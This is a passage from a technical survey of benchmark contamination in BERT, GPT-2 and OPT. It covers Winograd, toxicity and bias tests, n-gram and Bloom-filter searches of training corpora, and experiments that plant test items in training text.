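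Stories shares the test's style rather than its content. The highest score was only about 0.08 out of 1, so no document came close to reproducing the set of questions, and the selection did not use the answers. But the method would favour any page that quoted the questions. Trinh and Le found part of a related pronoun test in a very highly ranked document and removed it.

Training on the new corpus, Stories, seemed to help. The best single model trained on it scored 62.6%, about 17 questions better than the 56.4% scored by the best single model trained on other text. These scores do not show how much of the gain came from the corpus's resemblance to the test. The selection also excluded the unintelligible pages in Common Crawl, and models trained on Project Gutenberg books did better than those trained on unfiltered web pages. Clean narrative text with many pronouns might therefore have helped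 even if the team had chosen it without looking at the questions.

Of the three models, only OPT was trained on Stories. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on the original Winograd schemas and on WinoGrande, a larger set in the same form, so part of its training text had been selected with one of its tests in mind. GPT-2's creators knew about Trinh and Le's method but decided against it because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks their model would perform.

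Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, looked for the effect of similar sentences in the training text. For each question, they searched the training corpora and fine-tuning text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences in which the question's two main verb phrases appeared close together and in the same order. RoBERTa is the retrained version of BERT whose corpus included Stories.

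| Model | Accuracy with a similar sentence in the training text | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.2% (53 questions) | 69.5% (220 questions) |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% (252 questions) | 85.7% (21 questions) |

RoBERTa's much larger number of matches cannot be attributed to Stories alone. Its corpus also included news and web pages, and it was fine-tuned on a dataset made by rewording Winograd schemas. The accuracy gaps are also uncertain because each depends on a small group of questions. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that the questions with similar sentences might be easier. They also mark BERT's gap as statistically significant, but a standard test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.16.

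RoBERTa did slightly worse on the 236 questions with the strongest matches than on the rest. Many of the matching texts were exact copies of the question, often on pages about the Winograd test itself. An exact copy keeps the ambiguous pronoun, so it does not reveal the answer. A sentence such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" is less similar to the question about a man lifting his son, but much more useful, because "she" can only refer to Melissa. Input contamination may therefore be harmless here, while looser overlap helps. It is debatable whether the looser overlap is a fault, since learning from similar situations is one way to acquire common sense.

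### RealToxicityPrompts and the pages linked from Reddit

Tests of offensive or biased language raise the same issue in a different form, since many of them have no right answer for a model to memorise. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text. They took about 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText and gave a model the first half of each as a prompt. Perspective API, an automatic tool, then estimated the probability that a reader would find the model's continuation toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

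Unlike most outsiders, Gehman and colleagues could compare OpenWebText directly with WebText, GPT-2's training text. They searched for near-duplicates and found at least 2.3 million shared documents, an overlap of about 29%. OpenWebText is therefore a much less exact substitute for WebText than its almost identical size suggests. One reason is that the two collections cover periods that only partly overlap. The share of documents scored as toxic also differs, at 4.3% in WebText and 2.1% in OpenWebText.

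If the prompts are typical of OpenWebText, GPT-2 was trained on the sources of roughly three in ten of them. They may not be typical, because the team deliberately included many toxic sentences. OPT was probably trained on many of the sources too, through OpenWebText2.

Seeing the sentences used in RealToxicityPrompts during training could affect a model's result. Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half of the roughly 100,000 sentences scored above 0.5. The prompts are the openings of these sentences, and only about 22,000 of them scored above 0.5. At least 27,000 harmless-looking prompts must therefore come from toxic sentences. A model that had memorised such a sentence could complete it word for word, and this would count as a toxic response to a harmless prompt. The test cannot distinguish this from a general tendency to write offensively.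 Gehman and colleagues suggest that models may be memorising toxic training text, but they did not check how many continuations were copies.

The results in RealToxicityPrompts also cast doubt on the idea that Reddit is the main source of toxicity. The most toxic model in the comparison was GPT-1, GPT-2's predecessor, which OpenAI trained on BooksCorpus. Given 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-1 produced at least one toxic continuation for 60% of the non-toxic prompts, compared with 48% for GPT-2. Novels contain insults, threats and sex scenes, and BooksCorpus has an unusually large share of romance novels.

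### ETHOS and CrowS-Pairs

ETHOS is a set of 998 online comments that people have labelled as hate speech or not. Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2020) took some of the comments from YouTube and the rest from the Pushshift archive of Reddit, which was also a source of OPT's training text. They searched forums known for abuse, such as Incels and The_Donald, and used comments from October 2017 or earlier.

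OPT's training text may include some of the comments in the ETHOS test. A comment would be included only if it was in Meta's selection from the Reddit archive and on the longest chain of replies in its thread. Paid workers on a separate platform added the labels later, so training on the threads would expose OPT to the comments but not their labels (input contamination). Zhang and colleagues searched their corpus for a conversation from a dialogue test, but they report no similar search for ETHOS.

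*CrowS-Pairs* has no such direct connection with the training text. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid workers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One pair describes an important discovery that "you wouldn't expect" from a female astrophysicist in one sentence and from a male one in the other. Workers who wanted inspiration could start from a line of existing fiction or a short story, but the 1,508 pairs are otherwise new. A training corpus can therefore contain the same stereotypes, but not the sentences themselves.

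The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. A model with no preference would score 50. Nangia and colleagues designed the calculation for masked models. Each word that appears in both sentences is hidden in turn, and the model predicts it from the words on both sides, including those that name the group. Only these shared words are scored, so a model does not get a higher score just because one name is more common than another. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, notes that researchers also use CrowS-Pairs with next-token models, which need a different calculation. Scores for BERT and OPT are therefore not directly comparable.

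### OPT-175B compared with GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues ran all three tests on their largest model, OPT-175B, and on Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its paid interface. Both have about 175 billion parameters. The results for ETHOS are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged comments that were hateful with the share of hateful comments that the model flagged.

| ETHOS, examples given in the prompt | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B |
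|---|---|---|
| None | .628 | .667 |
| One | .616 | .713 |
| Several, two possible answers | .354 | .759 |
| Several, three possible answers | .672 | .812 |

OPT-175B was better than Davinci at recognising hate speech in every setting, but it showed more bias on CrowS-Pairs, scoring 69.5 to Davinci's 67.2. In a test using 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than either Davinci or PaLM, a large Google model.

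Zhang and colleagues suggest that all these results stem from the large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion in OPT's training data. A model trained on more abuse might be better at recognising it and more likely to repeat it. The explanation is plausible, since Reddit conversation may have made up about half of OPT's corpus. But comparing OPT-175B with Davinci cannot establish it. The two models also differ in their other training sources, their training procedures and the way outsiders access them, and any of these differences could produce a gap in the scores.

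Zhang and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, that OpenAI may have added safety controls to the Davinci interface that were not part of the original GPT-3. These controls could have lowered Davinci's ETHOS score by changing how it responded to offensive comments, even if the two models had learned the same things. They could also have made its continuations less toxic.

The ETHOS scores also depend heavily on how the test is run. To test OPT, Zhang and colleagues followed a procedure from *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (Chiu, Collins and Alexander, 2021), which used at most 243 comments. With several examples and three possible answers, *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* reports F1 scores for Davinci of .79 on racist comments and .77 on sexist ones, much closer to OPT's .812 than the .672 that Zhang and colleagues report for Davinci. The two teams may have combined their results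 differently, or the interface may have changed between the tests. Davinci's score of .354 with several examples and two possible answers is also suspiciously low, since it is far below its score with no examples.

OPT-175B's F1 score of 0.667 without examples is weak evidence that it can detect hateful comments. Half of the comments in Chiu and colleagues' main test were hateful, and a program that answered "yes" every time on such a set would get the same F1 score, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. If Zhang and colleagues kept the same balance, OPT may have done no better than a program that always answered "yes".

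The gap on CrowS-Pairs is about 35 of the 1,508 pairs, which is small enough that chance could account for it. To support their explanation, Zhang and colleagues also cite Nangia and colleagues as having shown, in the CrowS-Pairs paper, that the Pushshift Reddit archive contains more stereotypes than sources such as Wikipedia. Nangia and colleagues did not examine that archive. They wrote only that OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, "likely" contains more stereotyping text than Wikipedia.

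The results in the CrowS-Pairs paper show that training sources alone are a poor explanation for the models' scores. BERT scored 60.5, and RoBERTa, whose corpus includes OpenWebText, scored 64.1. But ALBERT, which was trained on the same two sources as BERT, scored highest, at 67.0. BERT was the smallest of the three and had the least training, so the differences may partly reflect how well each model had learned the patterns in its text.

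A simple explanation based on Reddit does not fit OPT-175B's results on other tests either. On StereoSet, a stereotype test, it showed slightly less bias than Davinci (59.9 compared with 60.8, where 50 means no preference). In a test of dialogue safety, Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with a smaller model pretrained on Reddit conversations. OPT-175B gave unsafe replies to 57% of openly unsafe messages, compared with 45% for the smaller model, but to only 3% of harmless messages, compared with 30%.

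### Removing one source at a time

To find out what different sources in the Pile contribute, Longpre and colleagues sorted its contents into nine groups and trained similar models, each without one group. They gave the models toxic and non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and other prompts about gender, race and religion. They also fine-tuned the models to identify toxic text.

| Group removed | Share of the data left | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after non-toxic prompts | Toxicity after prompts about identity | Overall change in toxic output | Change in ability to identify toxic text |
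|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | 93.1% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb | 93.1% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl | 73.1% | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Social | 98.8% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Wikipedia | 97.9% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 | +4.2 | −0.4 |

The overall change in toxic output is close to the average percentage change across the three sets of prompts. Removing books reduced toxic output most, which fits the high toxicity of GPT-1. Removing Wikipedia, which was only about 2% of the data, increased it, perhaps because the remaining text was on average less neutral in tone. The three removals that most reduced toxic output also most reduced the ability to identify toxic text.

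Longpre and colleagues found the same trade-off when they filtered C4, a collection of web pages, by toxicity. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxicity. This supports the general mechanism that Zhang and colleagues propose for OPT, in which exposure to toxic text makes a model better at recognising it and more likely to repeat it. The evidence about toxic output is not fully independent, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output.

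The differences between individual sources are less certain, because each row of the table describes a single model and the figures for identity prompts have margins of 0.6 to 0.8, larger than most of the differences between rows. The drop from 4.6 to 4.0, which accounts for most of the overall effect of removing books, is within those margins.

The OpenWeb result is harder to interpret because the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from OpenWebText, and the Pile contains an extended version of it. Removing this source produced the largest fall in toxicity after non-toxic prompts, from 45.4 to 42.1. The model may have learned less offensive language overall, but its training data also lacked many of the documents the prompts came from, so it had fewer chances to memorise their original endings. Testing with prompts from a source that none of the models was trained on would help separate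 the two explanations.

None of these models provides a direct test of the claim about Reddit. The Pile does not include the Pushshift archive, and the group labelled "Social" made up only 1.2% of the data. Removing that group lowered toxicity after toxic prompts and raised it after non-toxic ones, with almost no overall change. The equivalent experiment for OPT would be to retrain it with other text in place of the Reddit conversations.

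## Searching the training text for test items

When a benchmark and a training corpus share a source, test items could be in the training text, so researchers search the text for them. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta made one small check for OPT, and outside researchers have since searched the Pile, which supplied part of OPT's corpus. These searches reliably show that a corpus contains a particular string of words, but they are less reliable for showing whether the string raised a score, and they miss reworded test items.

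### How a search works

A search usually begins by normalising the text, which means removing differences that should not affect whether two passages match. A common choice is to convert everything to lower case, drop the punctuation and leave one space between words. The invented question "Who was the last keeper of the lighthouse at Skerrow Point?" then becomes "who was the last keeper of the lighthouse at skerrow point".

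Next, a program cuts the text into n-grams. The question has 11 words, so it contains four 8-grams, starting at "who", "was", "the" and "last". The program does the same to every document in the training corpus and stores the resulting n-grams, so it can look up each n-gram from the test.

Suppose the corpus includes the sentence "Ida Venn was the last keeper of the lighthouse at Skerrow Point." It contains three of the question's four 8-grams and gives the answer. The page about a different lighthouse in the earlier example contains only the first 8-gram. Researchers therefore need to decide how much of an item must match before they count it. Some count any item with a single match, while others require most of the item to match.

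The last step is to compare the model's scores on matching and clean items. Let c be the share of items that match, M the score on those items and C the score on the clean ones. The overall score A is the weighted average of the two:

A = c × M + (1 − c) × C, and therefore A − C = c × (M − C)

If 10% of the items match and the model scores 20 points higher on them, the overall score is 2 points above the clean score. A small share of matching items cannot change the overall score much, however well the model does on them. But A − C measures the effect of contamination only if the matching and clean items are equally hard.

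### Bloom filters

GPT-2's training corpus, WebText, contains billions of 8-grams, which would take up hundreds of gigabytes as plain text. A Bloom filter can check whether an 8-gram occurs in the corpus using much less space, because it doesn't store the 8-grams themselves.

The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn an n-gram into a position in the row. To add an n-gram, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look one up, it computes the positions again and checks whether all the bits there are 1, in which case the n-gram was probably added; if any bit is 0, it never was.

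For example, a Bloom filter might use a row of 20 bits and three hash functions. Adding one n-gram sets bits 3, 8 and 17, and adding another sets bits 5, 8 and 12. An n-gram with positions 3, 9 and 12 is certainly absent, because bit 9 is still 0. An n-gram with positions 3, 5 and 12 appears to be present though it was never added, because the other two have set all its bits. The filter can therefore give false positives but never false negatives.

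With m bits, N stored n-grams and k hash functions, the chance of a false positive is about:

p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With the best choice of k, the filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per n-gram for an error rate of p. That is about 14 bits for an error rate of one in a thousand and 38 bits for one in a hundred million. An 8-gram stored as text takes about 400 bits.

### The search of WebText

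Radford and colleagues put the normalised 8-grams of WebText into Bloom filters with a false-positive rate of at most one in a hundred million. As a check, they looked up a million generated strings and found none of them. This rules out a rate much above a few in a million, but a million strings are too few to confirm a rate as low as one in a hundred million. They then measured what share of the 8-grams in six standard test sets also occurred in WebText and, for comparison, in each test set's own training set.

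| Test set | 8-grams also in its own training set | 8-grams also in WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| Average | 5.9% | 3.2% |

For four of the six test sets, the official training set overlapped with the test set more than WebText did. For instance, one of WikiText-103's 60 test articles is also in its training set. Wikipedia's editors also reused paragraphs across related articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War. Earlier models were trained on these official training sets and GPT-2 was not, so on most of the six tests, overlap probably helped GPT-2 no more than it helped them.

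These percentages are shares of 8-grams, not of test items, and many of the matches are common phrases. WikiText-2, WikiText-103, enwik8 and text8 are made of Wikipedia text. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia's own pages from WebText, but the remaining overlap shows that some Wikipedia text was still there.

Radford and colleagues also looked at how overlap affected scores on several tests. On LAMBADA, the average overlap was 1.2%. GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 lower on passages with more than 15% overlap. Leaving out every passage with any overlap changed perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

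The change was bound to be small, because only about one passage in 200 had significant overlap. Even if GPT-2 had got all of those right only because of WebText, they would have added half a percentage point to its accuracy. We can therefore learn little from the result about how much a model gains from an item it has seen, and the result does not apply to OPT, whose training text included the novels themselves.

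Ten of the 273 Winograd schemas shared an 8-gram with WebText. Two of these were chance matches, and only one of the other eight appeared in a context that gave away the answer. That question could account for less than 0.4 percentage points of GPT-2's 70.7% score, which was about 7 points above the previous best.

The result for CoQA is harder to follow. CoQA consists of conversations in which one person asks another about a document, and its F1 score measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. About 15% of the documents in its news section were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on them. By the formula above, this raised the score for news by:

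0.15 × 3 = 0.45 F1

The published CoQA score is an average over five domains, and the paper reports a gain from overlap of about 0.5 to 1.0 F1. If each domain counts equally, the gain of 0.45 in news raises the average by only 0.09. The other four domains would need average gains of about 0.5 to 1.1 each to account for the rest, and the paper gives no figures for them. The authors may instead have meant a gain of 0.5 to 1.0 within a single domain, in which case 0.45 is close to the lower end. Either way, the gain is small next to GPT-2's score of 55. It also comes from the documents alone, because CoQA's questions and answers came out after the last links in WebText.

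OpenAI found *The Jungle Book* in WebText with the same search, so it reported Children's Book Test results for the validation portion, which had no significant overlap. It also checked the 30 factual questions that GPT-2 answered most confidently and found none of them in WebText.

Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap gave "a small but consistent benefit" to the reported results. They also found that GPT-2 predicted its training pages about as well as pages held out of training. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation, but a few documents memorised word for word would barely change an average over 8 million.

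### The checks on GPT-3 and OPT

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI tried to remove test items from the corpus before training. Its program searched for 13-grams that the corpus shared with any of the tests and cut them out along with some of the surrounding text. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books, and by the time the team found out, retraining would have cost too much. The team therefore compared scores with and without the matching items, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2.

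The search matched far more items this time. It flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed when the flagged items were removed. On LAMBADA, for example, it flagged 43% of the passages, and accuracy was 86.4% on the full test and 86.0% on the unflagged passages. It flagged over 90% of the items in some reading tests, but in every case the team examined, the corpus contained the passage and not the question with its answer.

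Meta's check on OPT was much narrower. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people who were each given a short description of a character to play. OPT had not been fine-tuned for dialogue, but it did about as well as BlenderBot 1, which had. Its perplexity was slightly worse (10.8 against 10.2), and the wording of its replies was slightly closer to that of the real ones. The team suspected that the conversations had leaked into the training corpus, so they searched it for the first conversation in the dataset and did not find it.

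One conversation is very weak evidence about thousands. A dataset can be spread over several files or pages, and a small change in formatting would defeat an exact search. The second half of the check gave better evidence. The organisers of ConvAI2 never published one of their test sets, and OPT's perplexity on it was 10.7, almost the same as on the public conversations. If OPT had benefited from seeing the public conversations, it should have done worse on the hidden ones.

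A hidden test set removes the need to search the corpus, but it comes from the same project as the public conversations and follows the same pattern. If OPT had learned that pattern from leaked conversations, it would have done better on both sets, and comparing them would not reveal the leak. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing OPT on a similar dataset released after the web pages in its corpus were collected, where its perplexity was 9.7.

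Of the three teams, only GPT-2's searched its training corpus systematically for test items. The OPT paper describes no such search for the 16 language tasks behind its main results, and the BERT paper describes none for any of its tasks.

### Outside searches of the Pile

Because the Pile is public, three other groups of researchers have been able to search it, using different tools and definitions of a match.

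Elazar and colleagues indexed the Pile and three other corpora with a search engine and searched them for 82 test sets. They chose tests whose items have at least two parts, such as a passage and a question, because the parts are unlikely to occur in the same document by chance. They counted an item if a single document contained all its parts word for word, in any order. They did not search for the answers, which can take many forms ("entailment" in one copy of a test may be "0" in another).

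In 67 of the 82 tests, fewer than 5% of the items appeared in any of the four corpora. The exceptions in the Pile include the Winograd schemas (32.2%) and WiC (18.6%), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The Winograd figure amounts to 88 schemas, compared with ten that shared any 8-gram with WebText. But like the copies that Emami and colleagues found, most of the 88 probably do not reveal the answer.

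The rule that every part of a test item must appear in the same document also misses some overlap. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in the Pile, but its rate is 0.00% because no document contained both a passage and its question. This result is reasonable for checking whether copies of the benchmark leaked, but a model trained on the Pile may still have seen the passages.

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, argued that developers should publish a searchable record of their training data, and built one for the Pile using a Bloom filter. To save space, they stored only consecutive 50-character blocks of the corpus rather than every run of 50 characters. To check a text, their program looks up every 50-character run in it and joins matches that start exactly 50 characters apart into longer chains. The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the data, and has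 a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand.

A copied text of 99 characters or more always contains at least one whole block, wherever the blocks begin, but a shorter text may contain none. The lighthouse question has 59 characters, so this method would find a copy of it about one time in five. Fifty characters is about the length of an 8-gram and is usually enough to identify a document. In a large sample of the Pile, 1.6% of 50-character strings occurred elsewhere, compared with 79% of 10-character strings.

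Marone and Van Durme measured overlap by dividing the length of the longest chain found for each text by the length expected if the whole text were in the Pile. The result was 40% for the reference summaries in XSum, a summarisation test made from BBC articles. Elazar and colleagues had found 3.3% of XSum's items in the Pile, counting an item only if all its parts were in one document. The 40% measures chain length rather than a share of items, but it is more worrying because the reference summaries are the test's answers. The filter also found a complete document from a 2020 English–Inuktitut translation test.

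### Infini-gram mini

The most recent of the three tools stores the whole text in a compressed index that can find strings of any length. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, used it to look for 24 benchmarks in the Pile and several larger collections of web pages. They take every 50-character string in a test item that begins at the start of a word, and calculate the share that occurs in the corpus at least once:

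η = (number of 50-character strings found in the corpus) / (number of 50-character strings in the item)

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if η is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if η is 80% or more.

The lighthouse question is just long enough for three such strings, which begin at "Who", "was" and "the". The results depend on what the corpus contains:

- A quiz page with the full question but no answer contains all three strings. η is 100% and the item is dirty.
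- The sentence "Ida Venn was the last keeper of the lighthouse at Skerrow Point" contains the second and third strings. η is 67% and the item is only suspicious, even though this sentence gives the answer.
- The same sentence with "point" in lower case contains none of them, because the search distinguishes capitals. η is 0% and the item is clean.

The score therefore measures how much of the wording is in the corpus, not how useful that wording would be to a model. For tests with more than 1,000 items, Xu and colleagues searched for a sample of 1,000. Their results for the Pile include these:

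| Benchmark | Items searched | Dirty | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1,000 | 13.2% | 5.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| CoQA (conversations about a document) | 500 | 8.0% | 37.8% |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia) | 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
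| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 1,000 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

Xu and colleagues then had a language model compare the dirty items with the documents that matched them. In the Pile, 72.5% of these items appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and another 4.5% appeared with the answer reworded. The answer was missing for 18.1%, and 3.1% were false alarms. Most of the dirty items are therefore cases of input-and-label contamination.

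The low figure for SQuAD is odd, since its passages come from Wikipedia, which the Pile includes. Xu and colleagues say they searched for the passage in reading tests and for the question in question-answering tests, but SQuAD is both, and they do not say which they used. A rate of 2.8% would be unsurprising for the questions, but for the passages it would mean that exact matching had missed nearly all the relevant articles, perhaps because of later edits or formatting differences.

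### What these results mean for OPT

Between them, Elazar et al. and Xu et al. searched the Pile for 14 of the 16 language tasks on which Meta tested OPT. Only the Winograd schemas, WiC and OpenBookQA had more than 2% of their items in the Pile. This is mildly reassuring, but OPT's exposure to the test items could be lower or higher than these figures.

Contamination could be lower in OPT's training data because Meta used only eight of the Pile's 22 parts. One of the dirty OpenBookQA items asks what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on. Xu and colleagues traced it to a research paper that used the question as an example. The paper is in the Pile's collection from the preprint server ArXiv, which Meta left out, so that document could not have exposed OPT to the answer. The highest rate that Elazar and colleagues found in the Pile was 45.5%, for a test of writing subject lines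 for Enron emails. Meta also left out the Pile's separate collection of those emails.

OPT's exposure could also be higher, because its corpus included news articles, Reddit threads and the Stories collection, which these searches did not cover. Both groups searched for the benchmarks' test sets, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the validation sets for at least some tasks.

Using one corpus as a substitute for another is risky even when the two are very similar, because collections made in the same way can differ greatly in contamination. The public page *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists the current results of the infini-gram mini searches, including the share of dirty items in successive releases of Common Crawl. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share was 0.7% in one release from 2025, 74.2% in the next on the list and 7.3% in the one after that. A jump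 this large suggests that a few pages held most of the test and that only one of the releases included them.

### Matching items may be easier

Comparing scores on matching and clean items has a basic weakness, because the matching items are not a random sample. An item may match because it uses common phrases or is about a well-known subject, and either could make it easier even for a model that had never seen it.

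One way to separate contamination from item difficulty is to give the same items to a model that could not have memorised them. Suppose 20% of a test's items match the training text, and a model scores 90% on these and 70% on the rest. Its overall score is 74%, so the estimated gain from contamination is 4 points. If a similar model trained on a different corpus scores 85% on the matching items and 70% on the rest, its overall score is 73%. Easier items then account for 3 of the 4 points, leaving 1 that contamination could explain.

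OpenAI had a result of this kind for GPT-3 on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects. The search flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy was 3 points lower on the unflagged items than on the whole test. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise far less, showed a similar drop. The team suspected that the flagged items were easier, since the people who wrote the test had copied some of them from web pages. It could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk.

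The same doubt applies to GPT-2's 3-point advantage on CoQA documents that were in WebText. These were news stories that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, which may be better known or more simply written than the others. If the matching items are instead harder than the rest, a real gain from contamination may not show up. Adding randomly chosen test items to the training text removes this problem.

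### The choice of n and threshold

The outcome also depends on settings that each team chooses for itself. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four ways of scoring a match on 13 benchmarks. They used seven models, including three from the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The four methods use:

- the share of an item's n-grams that occur in the corpus
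- the share of its tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram
- the same share of tokens, but with a few mismatches allowed within a match
- the share of its tokens in the longest single match

The last method is their own. It is meant to avoid high scores for items whose pieces come from many unrelated documents.

There is no list of truly contaminated items to check these methods against, so Singh and colleagues judged each method by its estimated performance gain, the overall score minus the clean score (A − C in the formula above). They reason that a good method should pick out the items that helped the model. Their procedure, ConTAM, tries every threshold and plots the gain against the share of items flagged. For each model and benchmark, they then chose the threshold where the gain was largest relative to its standard error.

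The longest-match method found a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other methods. Short n-grams worked best, and values of n above 8 missed items that seemed to matter. By this standard, GPT-2's 8-grams were a better choice than the 13-grams often used in the GPT-3 study. Searches that required a string to occur several times in the corpus also missed relevant items.

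The estimated gains for the biggest model, the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, were 18 points on a programming test and 25 on a collection of reasoning tasks. For the Pythia models, they were roughly 2 to 8 points. There was no meaningful gain on two other benchmarks, although the search flagged up to about half of their items.

Contamination results for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a short text, depend heavily on the search settings. Singh and colleagues found substantial contamination in the Pile, while Xu and colleagues found no dirty items in the same corpus. Singh and colleagues included the correct ending in the search and counted an item as contaminated if at least about a fifth of its tokens lay in matching 8-grams. Xu and colleagues required 80% of an item's 50-character strings to match. Both results can be correct because the two groups defined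 contamination differently.

The low threshold may be detecting common phrases rather than leaked test items. In HellaSwag, a model assigns a probability to each ending, and the most probable one counts as its answer. If the correct ending contains phrases that are common in the training text, the model may give it a higher probability even though the item was never there. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation and doubt whether such matches should count as contamination. N-gram searches with a low threshold will tend to confuse this effect with copying.

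Their method also tends to produce large estimates, because it chooses the threshold with the clearest gain. That gain will sometimes be noise, and the method will reliably choose any threshold that happens to separate easy items from hard ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons made after training show only correlation. The gains of 18 and 25 points are best read as differences between two groups of items, and contamination explains an unknown part of those differences.

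### Reworded test items

All these searches look for the same words in the same order. A page containing the question "Which keeper was the last to serve at the Skerrow Point light?" shares no 8-gram with the benchmark's version, but a model could learn the same thing from it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, call this soft contamination. They studied Olmo 3, a recent model with public training data, using 1% of its pretraining text and all the data from its later training, about 260 GB in total. They used another model to turn each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared these embeddings with those of the test items. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were equivalent to the test item, and the team checked 190 of its judgements by hand.

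They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems they tested from the contest site Codeforces. Infini-gram mini, by contrast, found no dirty MBPP items in the Pile and fewer than 2% in any of the web collections. The two studies searched different corpora, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 100%.

Many of these equivalents are probably not leaks. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that programmers have written up many times without knowing about the benchmark. A programming model arguably should learn to do it from such examples. The overlap becomes a problem if people take a high score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar tasks.

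To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's items and then tested it on both halves. On MBPP, the approximate gains in percentage points were:

| Fine-tuned on | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| exact copies | 17 | 2 |
| reworded copies | 9 | 7 |

On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, both kinds of copy raised scores by about 20 points on both halves. Fine-tuning on text that was only similar to the test items hardly helped on either benchmark. On a set of logic puzzles, however, reworded copies barely improved the score and in one version lowered it.

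Reworded test items probably have a smaller effect in pretraining than in these experiments. The fine-tuning data consisted of test items with worked solutions from a stronger model, whereas a reworded item in a pretraining corpus is one page among millions. The experiments also used a much more capable model than BERT, GPT-2 or OPT, and nobody has measured the effect of reworded items on those three.

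The gain on the other half matters for every comparison in this section, because subtracting the clean score from the overall score assumes that contamination left the clean items unaffected. If seeing some of a benchmark's items also helps a model with the rest, the clean score is too high and the subtraction underestimates the effect. Likewise, equal scores for OPT on the public and hidden ConvAI2 conversations could mean that leaked conversations had helped with neither set or with both.

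## Experiments that add test items to the training text

When a model does better on test items that a search found in its training text, those items may have been easier. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding randomly chosen test items to the training text before they train a model. Random selection spreads the easier and better-known items about evenly between the added group and the held-out group. If the model scores much higher on the added items, their presence in the training text is almost certainly the cause.

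Chance can still make one group slightly easier. Suppose each group has 1,000 items and a model trained on neither group gets about 35% of them right. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 2 percentage points:

√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

A gap of 1 or 2 points would therefore mean little, but chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 20.

Like a search, this comparison misses any benefit to test items that were not in the training text. The alternative is to train two models, one with the test items and one without, and give both the same test. The difference between their scores includes that benefit, but also random variation between training runs, so this method needs several runs of each kind.

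Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, combined the two designs. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on the same web text, but added extra passages and test items to the text for one model in each pair. They first deleted documents that already contained the planted text, then randomly assigned each passage or test item between 0 and 256 copies. Those with no copies are the held-out group, and the model trained without planted text is the control.

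### Labelled film reviews in BERT's training text

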